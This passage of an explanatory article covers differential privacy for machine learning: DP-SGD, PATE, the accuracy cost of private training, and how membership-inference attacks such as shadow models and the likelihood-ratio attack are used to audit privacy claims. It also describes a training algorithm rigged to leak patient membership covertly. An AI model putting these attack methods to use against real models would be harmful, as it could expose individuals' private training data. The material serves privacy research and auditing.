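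Rare values can cause the full doubling. Suppose a model flags a certain X-ray with probability 0.10 for almost every entry that position i could hold, but with probability 0.20 if the entry shows rare disease A and 0.05 if it shows rare disease B. The reference model's probability is about 0.10. The probabilities for the two diseases are each within a factor of 2 of the reference, but they differ from each other by a factor of 4.

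The step from random replacement to differential privacy relies on the condition holding for every training set and every value of the entry. A condition that holds only on average is much weaker. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a certain diagnosis, and the algorithm reports it whenever it appears in the training set. If nobody else in the training set has the diagnosis, randomly replacing an ordinary patient's entry changes the chance of a report by 0.0001, while replacing the entry of a patient who has it changes that chance by 0.9999. The average change over the population is only about 0.0002, even though the algorithm completely exposes the patient with the diagnosis.

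### What an observer may come to believe

Kasiviswanathan and Smith also translate differential privacy into a limit on beliefs. Their observer may start with any beliefs at all about the training set. They compare what the observer believes after seeing a result with what the observer would have believed, given the same result, in a world where a fixed default entry had replaced Mr X's. If the algorithm is ε-differentially private, the total variation distance between the two sets of beliefs is at most

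e^ε − 1

for every result, every person and every set of initial beliefs. With ε = 0.1, Mr X's record can therefore shift the observer's probability for any statement about the patients by at most about 10.5 percentage points.

The proof works because, for every possible training set, the chance of the result differs between the two worlds by a factor of at most e^ε. R(S) obeys the same limit when a random entry replaces the default one, so the theorem also applies to the random-replacement reference model.

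Once ε passes 0.69, e^ε − 1 is greater than 1 and the bound is empty. A more careful calculation gives a bound that never becomes empty. The odds between any two possible training sets can differ between the two worlds by a factor of at most e^(2ε), and such a change cannot shift a probability by more than

(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

For ε = 1, this is 0.46. The same expression is the largest total variation distance that ε-differential privacy permits between models trained on D and D′, so it also converts ε into τ.

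Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove a partial converse: an algorithm that keeps the two sets of beliefs close enough is also differentially private, with a somewhat larger ε.

When δ is above 0, their theorem requires a much smaller δ than the lecture slides do. If δ < (1 − e^(−ε))²/n, then with probability at least 1 − 4√(nδ) the two sets of beliefs are within e^(3ε) − 1 + 2√(nδ) of each other. For 10,000 patients, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the beliefs are within 0.35 of each other with probability at least 99.6%. The theorem does not apply if δ is 10⁻⁵, even though that is a tenth of 1/n.

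An observer who knows every other entry is easier to analyse. If δ is 0, the result can change this observer's odds between two values of Mr X's entry by a factor of at most e^ε. The table shows how much the result can change the observer's belief that Mr X has a disease if they initially think there is a 1% chance. It also shows the highest possible winning rate in a distinguishing game.

| ε | Best winning rate | A belief of 1% can rise to |
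|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

The usual way to train a differentially private neural network is to modify stochastic gradient descent. As Abadi and colleagues explain, it is hard to work out how much the final parameters depend on any one entry. But entries affect the parameters only through gradients, the lists of numbers that give the direction and size of each adjustment. Limiting and blurring the gradients is therefore enough. Each step of the modified procedure, called DP-SGD, goes as follows:

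1. Sample a batch by including each entry with a small probability, such as 1%.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each entry in the batch. (Ordinary training needs only their average.)
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise from a bell curve to every number in the total. The standard deviation of the noise is σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
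5. Divide by the expected batch size and adjust the parameters as usual.
6. Add this step's privacy loss to a running total, and stop training before the total exceeds the chosen ε and δ.

Without clipping, one unusual X-ray could have a gradient too large for any fixed amount of noise to hide. Clipping also rules out some common techniques. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* that batch normalisation is incompatible with DP-SGD because it rescales each image's signals using the rest of the batch, which lets one image affect the gradients of others.

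The amount of noise the hospital needs depends on whether it considers removing Mr X's record or replacing it with another. Removing the record takes one clipped gradient out of the total, which changes the total by a length of at most C. Replacing it takes out one gradient and adds another, which can change the total by up to 2C. For example, if C is 1, replacing (0.6, 0.8) with (−0.6, −0.8) changes the total by (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2. The most that one record can change the total is called the sensitivity. It is twice as large for replacement, so the hospital needs twice as much noise for the same ε.

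Many published values of ε are for adding or removing an entry, as in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026). To get the replace-one guarantee, a reader can safely double such an ε, though δ also grows.

The last step, accounting, makes a great difference to the final number. Suppose one noisy step has ε = 1 for the entries in its batch. Mr X's record is in the batch only 1% of the time, and Rao and colleagues give the formula for the resulting reduction:

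ln(1 + 0.01 · (e¹ − 1)) ≈ 0.017.

Over 1,000 steps, simple addition gives a total of about 17, compared with 1,000 if every step used every record. Even 17 is pessimistic, because the noise makes the result look more typical of training with Mr X's record at some steps and less typical at others, so the evidence partly cancels. A standard theorem called advanced composition reduces the total to about 2.9 but adds 0.00001 to δ. Newer methods track the noise in more detail and usually give even smaller totals.

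The reduction from sampling applies only if the observer does not know which records were in which batch. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) could not use this reduction for Google's phone keyboard because their system's operator can see which phones' data go into each round.

Mokhtari and colleagues warn that it is "notoriously easy to have bugs in a proof of DP", so their public leaderboard marks every new result as unverified until somebody reproduces it and checks the proof.

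### Teachers and a student

Another method, called private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE), leaves the training procedure unchanged. The hospital divides its records into, say, 100 separate groups and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers then vote on a diagnosis for each of a set of public, unlabeled X-rays. The hospital adds noise to the vote counts and labels each X-ray with the diagnosis that has the highest noisy count. It then trains a "student" model on the public X-rays and their new labels. The hospital publishes the student and can discard the teachers.

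Mr X's record is in only one teacher's training data, so replacing it can change only one vote. If 90 of the 100 teachers agree, neither his record nor a modest amount of noise will change the label. Observers can inspect all the student's parameters and query it as often as they like without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the student has learned about the patients only through the noisy votes.

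Abadi and colleagues, who include inventors of both methods, compare adding noise to gradient descent to "open-heart surgery" on the learning algorithm. They think ordinary users will find PATE easier to understand. However, each label uses up some of the privacy budget, so the hospital can ask for only a limited number, and it needs suitable public X-rays. The student also can't learn about a disease that only one patient has, because the 99 teachers that haven't seen it would outvote the one that has.

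### What private training costs

The loss of accuracy is largest when developers train from scratch. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary training can exceed 95% accuracy. *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that DP-SGD reached 58% at ε = 1, 73% at ε = 4 and 80% at ε = 8.

Rao and colleagues report 83% at ε = 1 with their own method, but it protects only the images and treats their labels as public. That may suit a company whose labels aren't sensitive. In the pneumonia hospital, the label is the diagnosis, so the method would leave much of what patients want to keep secret unprotected.

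Mokhtari and colleagues argue that photographs of everyday objects are a poor guide to medical data. They tested DP-SGD on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina, and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The table shows their results for one type of network, a Wide-ResNet, with and without earlier training on public photographs from ImageNet.

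| Images | Earlier public training | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | None | 76.9% | 77.8% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| Chest | ImageNet | 78.5% | 79.4% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| Retina | None | 55.5% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| Retina | ImageNet | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

The best private results cited for chest X-rays are higher, at 86.3% for ε = 1 and 89.2% for ε = 8, against 93.7% without privacy. Those private models were also pretrained on public photographs. Public pretraining helps, especially for retinal images, but the privacy guarantee does not cover the public data.

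These values of ε protect a single image, and the chest dataset has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 each. A rule called group privacy, which the University of Waterloo slides state, converts a guarantee for one entry into one for k entries:

(ε, δ) becomes (kε, k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ).

For a patient with three X-rays, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ become ε = 3 and δ ≈ 0.00002. But if ε starts at 8, the new δ is about 27, and since no probability exceeds 1, the rule guarantees the patient nothing. A direct calculation for three images might give a better result, but counting each patient as one entry avoids the problem.

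Language models also lose accuracy when developers use private training to turn them into classifiers. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. Without private training, the model sorted news stories into topics with 90% accuracy, but accuracy was 75% at ε = 3 and 77% at ε = 8. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 80% to 46% at ε = 3 and 48% at ε = 8. Raising ε from 3 to 8 multiplied the permitted ratio by almost 150 but improved accuracy by only about two percentage points on each task.

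In these experiments, the private stage came after ordinary training on a huge collection of text. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) point out in *VaultGemma* that the text from the ordinary training has no protection, and that calling the result "private" can mislead. They trained their own model, Google's one-billion-parameter VaultGemma, using DP-SGD from the start, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

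VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B, a comparable model trained without differential privacy, answered 40% correctly. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a passage, VaultGemma scored 39% and Gemma 3 1B scored 61%. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues consider VaultGemma roughly as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier.

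Training also took a great deal of computation. It ran on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips for 100,000 steps, each using a batch of about 518,000 pieces of text. That is about 53 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly four times the size of the 13-trillion-token dataset. Large batches help because the noise in each step has a fixed size, so it matters less when more gradients go into the total. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) recommend a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training would use.

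The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee compares training with a run in which one sequence's contribution is set to zero, which resembles blanking an entry. By the group-privacy rule, the guarantee for replacing one sequence with another is ε = 4. Repeated text has less protection because the developers counted each copy separately. They sampled some documents up to seven times, and for a one-sequence document with seven copies the rule gives ε = 14.

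Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". This is probably true of most facts, but the guarantee is weaker, because at ε = 2 an observer might still win 88% of distinguishing games.

Private training can also make a language model's writing less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles about AI products that did not exist when it was first built. They had it write articles on the same topics and checked each factual claim against the originals. After training without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct. With differential privacy protecting each sequence of 512 tokens, the figure was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. GPT-J scored 32.9% before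 this training, so at ε = 8 it had learned nothing measurable about the new products, but it still wrote confidently wrong articles about them.

Google's phone keyboard is a much more encouraging case. Daly and colleagues trained an English model to suggest and correct words on the keyboard, and tested it on 3.5 million phones. People typed as fast as they had with the previous model and changed the suggestions about as often. The protected unit is everything one phone contributes, which is closer to a person than a sequence or an image is.

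Daly and colleagues measure total privacy loss by another quantity, ρ, which fell from 0.641 for the previous model to 0.215. The usual conversion is ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)), so at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε fell from about 8.3 to 4.7.

Much of the improvement came from better scheduling. The old system could use a phone's data only when the phone was idle and charging, so some phones took part much more often than others. In the new system, phones upload encrypted data beforehand, and protected servers spread each phone's contributions evenly. For a similar English model, no phone took part more than three times in 5,000 rounds, compared with up to eight before. Outsiders can also check which programs the servers may run on the data.

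The keyboard has data from millions of phones, but the system has so far trained only models with up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth the size of VaultGemma. A hospital with a few thousand X-rays is unlikely to do as well.

### Does a large ε mean anything?

Rao and colleagues give 0.1 to 10 as the typical range for ε, but some developers use far higher values. The University of Waterloo slides describe experiments that Jayaraman and Evans published in 2019, in which private training avoided losing accuracy only when ε was above 100. Even at ε values of 100 and 1,000, the attacks they tried revealed little about who was in the training set.

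Supporters of large ε values can point out that the proof assumes an unusually powerful observer, who knows every other record and sees the noisy gradients from every training step. The proof also allows for the possibility that Mr X's record is the hardest one to hide. Someone who can only query the finished classifier will usually do much worse. The calculated ε may also be too high because of the accounting method. Mokhtari and colleagues note that a better method can lower ε without any change to the training.

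The slides conclude that ε = 100 might be acceptable in practice, but that the guarantee is "already meaningless at that point", so a developer might as well use a defence without differential privacy. They are right about the guarantee, because the permitted ratio, e^100, has 44 digits, and a bound that large rules out nothing an observer could want to do.

Even when the total ε is 100, DP-SGD clips every gradient and adds noise at every step, so no single record can dominate the training. Many other defences have no comparable limit and may block only the attacks their designers thought of. A large ε alone therefore doesn't justify switching to another defence.

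Values of ε around 8 are harder to judge, because the protection depends on what the observer already believes. An observer who begins with a 1% belief that Mr X has a disease could end up 97% sure, while one who begins with a belief of one in a million could reach only about 0.3%. The guarantee may therefore still offer some protection against a stranger searching a large population, but it offers little against an acquaintance who already has a suspicion.

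The protected unit matters as much as ε. VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to a single training sequence, so if a person's writing fills 50 sequences, the group-privacy rule gives that person an ε of 100. The keyboard's ε of 4.7 covers all the text the system used from one person's typing on one phone. When a person's ε is as large as 100, any argument that the model keeps their data confidential has to be based on how well actual attacks perform.

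## How is a claim of confidentiality tested?

The random-replacement definition describes an experiment that a tester can run. To measure how well a hospital protects Mr X's record, the tester trains many models on the real training set. The tester also trains many reference models, each with a different random record in place of his. An observer then examines one model at a time and guesses whether it was trained on Mr X's record.

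Suppose the tester trains 1,000 models of each kind, and the observer guesses "real" whenever a model gives Mr X's X-ray the right diagnosis with a confidence above 0.9. The observer guesses "real" for 700 of the real models and 400 of the reference models. The true-positive rate (the share of real models that the observer recognises) is therefore 70%, and the false-positive rate (the share of reference models that the observer mistakes for real ones) is 40%. The total variation distance is at least the difference between the two rates, or about 0.3, so the classifier fails the definition for any τ well below that.

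*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, the multi-run protocol, which adds a record instead of replacing one. Such tests are simple but take a lot of computation. The hospital would need 2,000 training runs to learn about one patient, so most researchers use tests that take less computation.

### Testing many records at once

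Yeom and colleagues define a membership experiment that needs only one model for each game:

1. A referee draws a training set from the population and trains a model on it.
2. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee picks a random entry from the training set. On tails, the referee draws a fresh entry from the population.
3. The observer gets the entry and access to the model, and guesses how the coin landed.

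This is an average version of the random-replacement test, because when the hospital replaces a patient's record, the reference model is trained without that record. Yeom and colleagues define the membership advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is twice the advantage defined for distinguishing games. If the approximate form holds for every training set, the membership advantage is at most τ.

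A simple attack shows how this advantage depends on overfitting. The observer guesses "member" whenever the model labels the entry correctly. The true-positive rate is then the model's accuracy on its training data, and the false-positive rate is its accuracy on new data. The membership advantage is the gap between the two, which is also the average memorisation. Any classifier with such a gap leaks information about membership, even if it outputs only labels.

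Observers can do better if they know how large the errors usually are. In the earlier example of a dose formula, the standard deviation of the error was 2.5 mg for training patients and 5 mg for everyone else. The best rule is to guess "member" when the error is below about 3.4 mg. The error is that small for 83% of training patients and 50% of other people, so the membership advantage is about 0.32. An attacker who used the same formula to infer a gene variant had an attribute advantage of only 0.14.

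Yeom and colleagues prove that anyone with an attribute attack can turn it into a membership attack with the same advantage. The observer hides the gene variant, runs the attribute attack, and guesses "member" if the result is correct. This is one reason testers concentrate on membership, which *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls the most general form of data leakage.

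However, a model can leak without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues show this with a training algorithm rigged to help an observer who holds the same secret keys. For each patient, the algorithm uses the keys to compute several random-looking inputs and labels, and adds them to the training data. The observer later computes the same inputs for a patient and checks whether the model gives the expected labels. With ten inputs and two possible labels, someone who was not in the training data would pass this check by chance about once in 1,000 times. The model behaves almost normally on real images, so comparing its accuracy on training images and new images would not reveal the leak. Yeom and colleagues built neural networks that leaked in this way and lost very little accuracy.

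### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues, who coined the term "membership inference attack", did not rely on a fixed rule such as "guess 'member' if the label is right". They trained a classifier to find the rule:

1. The attacker collects records similar to the ones the target model learned from.
2. The attacker trains several "shadow models" on these records, imitating the target's training as closely as possible.
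3. The attacker knows which records each shadow model learned from, so the attacker can label its outputs "in" or "out".
4. The attacker trains a second classifier to tell the "in" outputs from the "out" outputs, then applies it to the target's outputs.

Shokri and colleagues attacked models they had built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. The companies did not reveal their learning algorithms, so the researchers used the same services to build the shadow models. On records of hospital stays in Texas, the attack was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

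The attack can also work when the attacker has no records similar to the training data. The attacker starts with a random record, changes a few details at a time, and keeps each change that makes the target model more confident. The resulting records resemble the training data closely enough to train shadow models.

### Why average accuracy is misleading

Researchers usually reported the accuracy of these attacks until Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that accuracy is the wrong measure. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both are 50.05% accurate on average, but the first completely exposes one person in 1,000, while the second is practically useless.

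They found a similar problem in a real attack, which guesses "member" when the model's loss on an image is low. Against a network trained on half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack was 60% accurate. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most confident, the guess "member" was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, "non-member" was right every time. The attack was good at identifying images that the network had not been trained on, which does little harm.

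Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that setting, the true-positive rate is the share of training entries that an attacker can identify while mistaking only one in 1,000 other entries for training data.

The low-loss attack fails by this measure because it uses the same threshold for every image. Most models are confident about a typical X-ray whether or not it was in the training set, but they may be confident about a strange one only after training on it. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues developed, adjusts for this:

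1. The attacker trains shadow models on random samples of data, so that half of them learn from the entry in question and half do not.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker records the confidence p in the entry's correct label and converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the "in" models and another to the "out" models.
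4. The attacker computes the same value for the target model and divides its probability density under the "in" curve by its density under the "out" curve. A high ratio suggests that the entry was in the training set.

Suppose the target model assigns a confidence of 0.97 to the correct diagnosis for Mr X's X-ray, which converts to about 3.5. For his unusual X-ray, the "in" curve is centred on 4 and the "out" curve on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is about 19, which is strong evidence that he was in the training set. For a typical X-ray with the same confidence, the curves might be centred on 4 and 3.8. The ratio is then about 0.9, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

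Carlini and colleagues tested their attack and several older ones on the same networks. Their version of the Shokri attack was slightly stronger than the original because the shadow models' training data overlapped with the target model's.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: true positives at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: true positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
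| Low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with a trained classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The likelihood-ratio attack is only a few points more accurate than the Shokri attack on CIFAR-10, but it identifies 28 times as many members at the low false-positive rate. An older attack by Long and co-authors was only 53.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, yet it identified 2.2% of members at the same false-positive rate because it made high-confidence predictions only for outliers.

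The full attack requires new shadow models for each new batch of entries. A version that needs less computation uses only "out" models, which the attacker can train in advance. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

These results also complicate the link with overfitting. The attack's average success rose with the gap between training and test accuracy, as Yeom and colleagues would predict. But at low false-positive rates, the CIFAR-10 networks were easier to attack than the ImageNet ones, even though their gap was much smaller. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the attack's success is strongly related to the ratio of test loss to training loss, and suggests this ratio as an easily computed warning sign. It could be useful for monitoring, but a low ratio would not rule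 out a few badly exposed patients.

### From an attack to a bound on ε

An attack can also check a claim of differential privacy. Let S be the set of models for which the observer guesses "member". The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that training with the entry produces a model in S. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the same probability without the entry. Differential privacy applies to every set of models, including this one, so

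TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If an attack has a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. A developer who claimed an ε of 1 must have made a mistake in the proof or the program. The bound also holds when the reference is a random replacement, but the tester must then compare the result with the developer's ε for replacing an entry, not for removing one.

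The formula is another reason to look at low false-positive rates. For the likelihood-ratio attack on CIFAR-10, a true-positive rate of 8.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% implies an ε of at least 4.4, ignoring sampling error. The same attack's accuracy of 63.8% implies only that ε is at least 0.57.

A tester only has estimates of the two rates, so sampling error matters a great deal. Suppose the observer guesses "member" for 100 of 1,000 models trained with the entry and 10 of 1,000 trained without it. Allowing for sampling error, the true-positive rate could be as low as 8.2% and the false-positive rate as high as 1.8%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that ε is at least 1.5.

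*UniAud* (2025) points out that even a perfect attack cannot prove an arbitrarily large ε. If the observer identified all 2,000 models correctly, each error rate could still be as high as 0.37%. The tester could then show only that ε is at least 5.6. A developer who claims an ε of 8 would pass this test even if the model leaked everything about the entry.

In many published audits, the tester tries many thresholds, such as a confidence of 0.90 or 0.95, and reports whichever gives the highest bound. This is a subtler statistical mistake. Some threshold will usually give a high bound by luck, so the stated confidence level is wrong. Dorseuil and colleagues measured the effect by simulating 10,000 audits of a mechanism with a known privacy level. The stated confidence was 95%, so at most 5% of the bounds should have exceeded the true value. In the worst case, 19.4% did, which means a regulator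 using such an audit could wrongly accuse almost one honest developer in five.

Auditors can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold in advance or on separate data, or by requiring stronger evidence when they try several. When Dorseuil and colleagues applied valid methods to earlier audits that had chosen the best threshold afterwards, the bounds fell by 5% to 93%. For example, the lower bound for a model with a proven ε of 4 fell from 3.11 to 1.84 under the best valid method. Part of the fall occurs because the valid methods are more conservative than necessary. The older figures are still reasonable estimates of leakage, but they are not guaranteed lower bounds.

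### Auditing with one training run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to avoid training hundreds of models. They test many entries, called canaries, in the same run:

1. The tester chooses, say, 1,000 canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training set.
2. The tester trains one model on the chosen canaries and the ordinary data.
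3. The tester gives each canary a score, for instance by how low the model's loss on it is.
4. The tester guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and may skip the rest.
5. The tester counts the correct guesses.

The difficulty is that all the guesses depend on the same model, so they are not independent. Steinke and colleagues prove that this does not matter much. If the algorithm is ε-differentially private, the number of correct guesses is no more likely to be high than if each guess were right independently with probability

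e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

For ε = 1, this is about 73%. If the tester makes 1,000 guesses and gets 800 right, that is too many for an ε of 1 to be plausible. A simple version of their bound shows, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least 1.16. (A positive δ weakens the result slightly.)

In their main example, Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4. The audit showed that ε was at least 1.8 for an observer who could see the weights throughout training. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

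The true ε could be anywhere between 1.8 and 4, and later researchers have tried to narrow such gaps. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) observes that the original method, however carefully the tester sets it up, leaves a gap even for a mechanism that only adds bell-curve noise to a number. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report bounds that match the proven values for several algorithms, including some with a positive δ.

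Other improvements come from using more of the available information. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) replaces the simple score with a stronger membership attack, which raised the bound up to threefold in some cases. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) add up the signals from all the canaries instead of turning each score into a yes-or-no guess, because such a guess discards the strength of the evidence. The total approximately follows a bell curve, which gives a tighter bound when the observer can see every training step.

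Testers can also skew a one-run audit by trying several numbers of guesses and choosing the best result afterwards. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated Steinke and colleagues' experiment with a valid method, the average bound fell from 0.55 to 0.36 for a proven ε of 1, and from 3.57 to about 3.1 for a proven ε of 8. They note that one-run audits are still not tight for observers who see only the finished model's outputs.

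Some testers receive a model that somebody else has already trained, so they cannot control the training. Methods such as the one in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) are meant for this situation. Dorseuil and colleagues explain that zero-run audits either use data that the developer held out of training or correct for differences between the training data and newer data. Because the training entries were not chosen at random, the tester has to justify the comparison in some other way.

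### Tests on language models

Early tests on large language models show what can go wrong with that comparison. Researchers often knew when a model's training data ended, but not exactly which texts it had seen. They took older texts as members and texts from after the cutoff as non-members. Several attacks then seemed to work well, with an AUC of about 0.8. (Here, the AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member.)

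But texts from different periods differ in subject and vocabulary. An observer can guess, without consulting any model, that an article about a recent election is new. Das and co-authors showed that, on several of these tests, classifiers with no access to the model could beat the published attacks. In fairer tests, where members and non-members came from the same source, most attacks did barely better than chance.

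These failures could mean that language models leak little about individual texts, or that the attacks were weak. Most of the attacks avoided training shadow models, which takes a lot of compute at this scale. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, however, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on web text. Each training set was a random half of a fixed pool, so members and non-members came from the same distribution. They then ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 shadow models.

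The attack clearly beat chance, but not by much. When models saw each text once and the amount of text suited their size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model had an AUC of 0.553. Repeating the training data made the attack considerably more accurate, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

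The results for individual texts were also unstable. Many texts were so close to the borderline that a different random order of training data could change the attacker's guess. Even so, of the 1,000 texts with the strongest evidence of membership, 713 were members. An attacker with far fewer resources would probably do worse.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to running the random-replacement experiment. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the model's training data and the order in which training used them. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how well the model predicted them, and chose one document from each pair by coin toss. They then repeated the last stage of training, which covers 50 billion tokens, with the chosen documents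 in place of some of the original text. The institute's own model served as the reference, since it was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replaced text.

For documents new to the model, one appearance in training made each token about 2.2% more probable on average, compared with the document's partner. The effect was in the expected direction in 85% of pairs. This is very strong evidence that training on a document leaves a trace in the model.

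Identifying a particular document was much harder. Even with the institute's model for comparison, the AUC was 0.767, and the attack identified only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. A refined score that allowed for the noise in each document raised that share to 8.8%. If only 0.2% of the candidate documents were members, more than 99 in 100 of the documents flagged by the basic attack would not be members.

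Results again varied widely around the average. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic attack caught 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, but only 5.5% of research papers. Repetition again made text easier to catch. The attack caught about 6% of papers that appeared once, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies.

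Evidence also accumulates across documents. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data. A publisher might therefore be able to show that a developer used its archive, even if it could not prove that any one article was used.

The experiment is not an exact test of the definition, because the two models differed in thousands of documents at once. Research papers that neither model had trained on also became more probable in the new model, by about 4.3% per token, probably because most of the inserted text came from other research papers. This increase was larger than the 2.3% that a paper gained from its own inclusion.

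### Choosing the replacements

That side effect shows why non-members must come from the same distribution as members. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers the model had never seen with Stack Exchange posts it had also never seen, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Using more documents would not fix this error, because the difference between papers and posts does not shrink as the sample grows.

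In the membership experiment by Yeom and colleagues, members and strangers come from the same population, so any particular X-ray is equally likely to be either. The observer can therefore do better than chance only by using the model. If the hospital instead tests its classifier with strangers' X-rays from a newer scanner, an observer can win every game by looking at image quality alone.

A tester can check for this mistake by running the attack without the model, or on a model that trained on neither group. The attack should then do no better than chance. Banaei and colleagues caught a flaw in one of their comparisons this way. They had inserted papers as code in LaTeX, a typesetting language that scientists use, but had kept the matching papers as text from PDF files. The institute's model, which had trained on neither, could separate the two groups with an AUC of 0.84. When they compared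 papers in the same format, the AUC fell to about 0.48, which is close to chance.

### When an attack fails

If the replacements are properly matched and the statistics are sound, a successful attack proves that the model leaks. A failed attack proves much less, because a better attack might succeed. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the low-loss attack found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4% of them. In the OLMo experiment, attacks that used no second model for comparison had AUCs of at most 0.57, even though the trace they were meant to detect was clearly present. A tester without the secret keys is also unlikely to find the leak that Yeom and colleagues planted.

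Testers can also miss a leak by trying the right attack on the wrong records. Suppose one of a hospital's 10,000 patients has a rare disease, and the classifier exposes this patient completely. A test on 100 random patients would miss the leak 99% of the time. Auditors therefore often design canaries to be easy to detect. If the observer cannot find even these, ordinary records are probably safer, provided the canaries are at least as exposed as the most unusual patient.

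A developer who cites failed attacks as evidence of confidentiality should state which attacks the testers tried, what access the observer had and how the testers chose the records. Without a proof that ε is small, the developer may also have to retest the model whenever someone publishes a stronger attack.

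## What does the definition leave unprotected?

The random-replacement definition protects one training entry at a time. A model can therefore satisfy the definition and still reveal a secret that many entries share, or a fact about the training set as a whole. The definition also doesn't apply to information that was never a training entry, such as a question that someone types into the finished model. Changing the definition closes some of these gaps, but usually makes the model less useful or requires someone to decide in advance what is secret.

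### Secrets that appear more than once

Suppose Mr X and nine of his relatives are among the 101 patients in the majority-vote hospital, and all ten have the same inherited disease. The hospital uses the 21-step version of the vote, so replacing one label with a coin toss changes the probability of reporting "yes" by at most 0.024. Replacing Mr X's label does little to hide the family's disease, because his nine relatives' labels are still in the data.

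To hide the disease, the hospital would have to replace all ten labels. If 45 of the other 91 patients have the label "yes", the real classifier outputs "yes" 71% of the time. Replacing the family's labels with ten coin tosses lowers this to about 48%. The distance between the two is 0.24, ten times the limit for one label.

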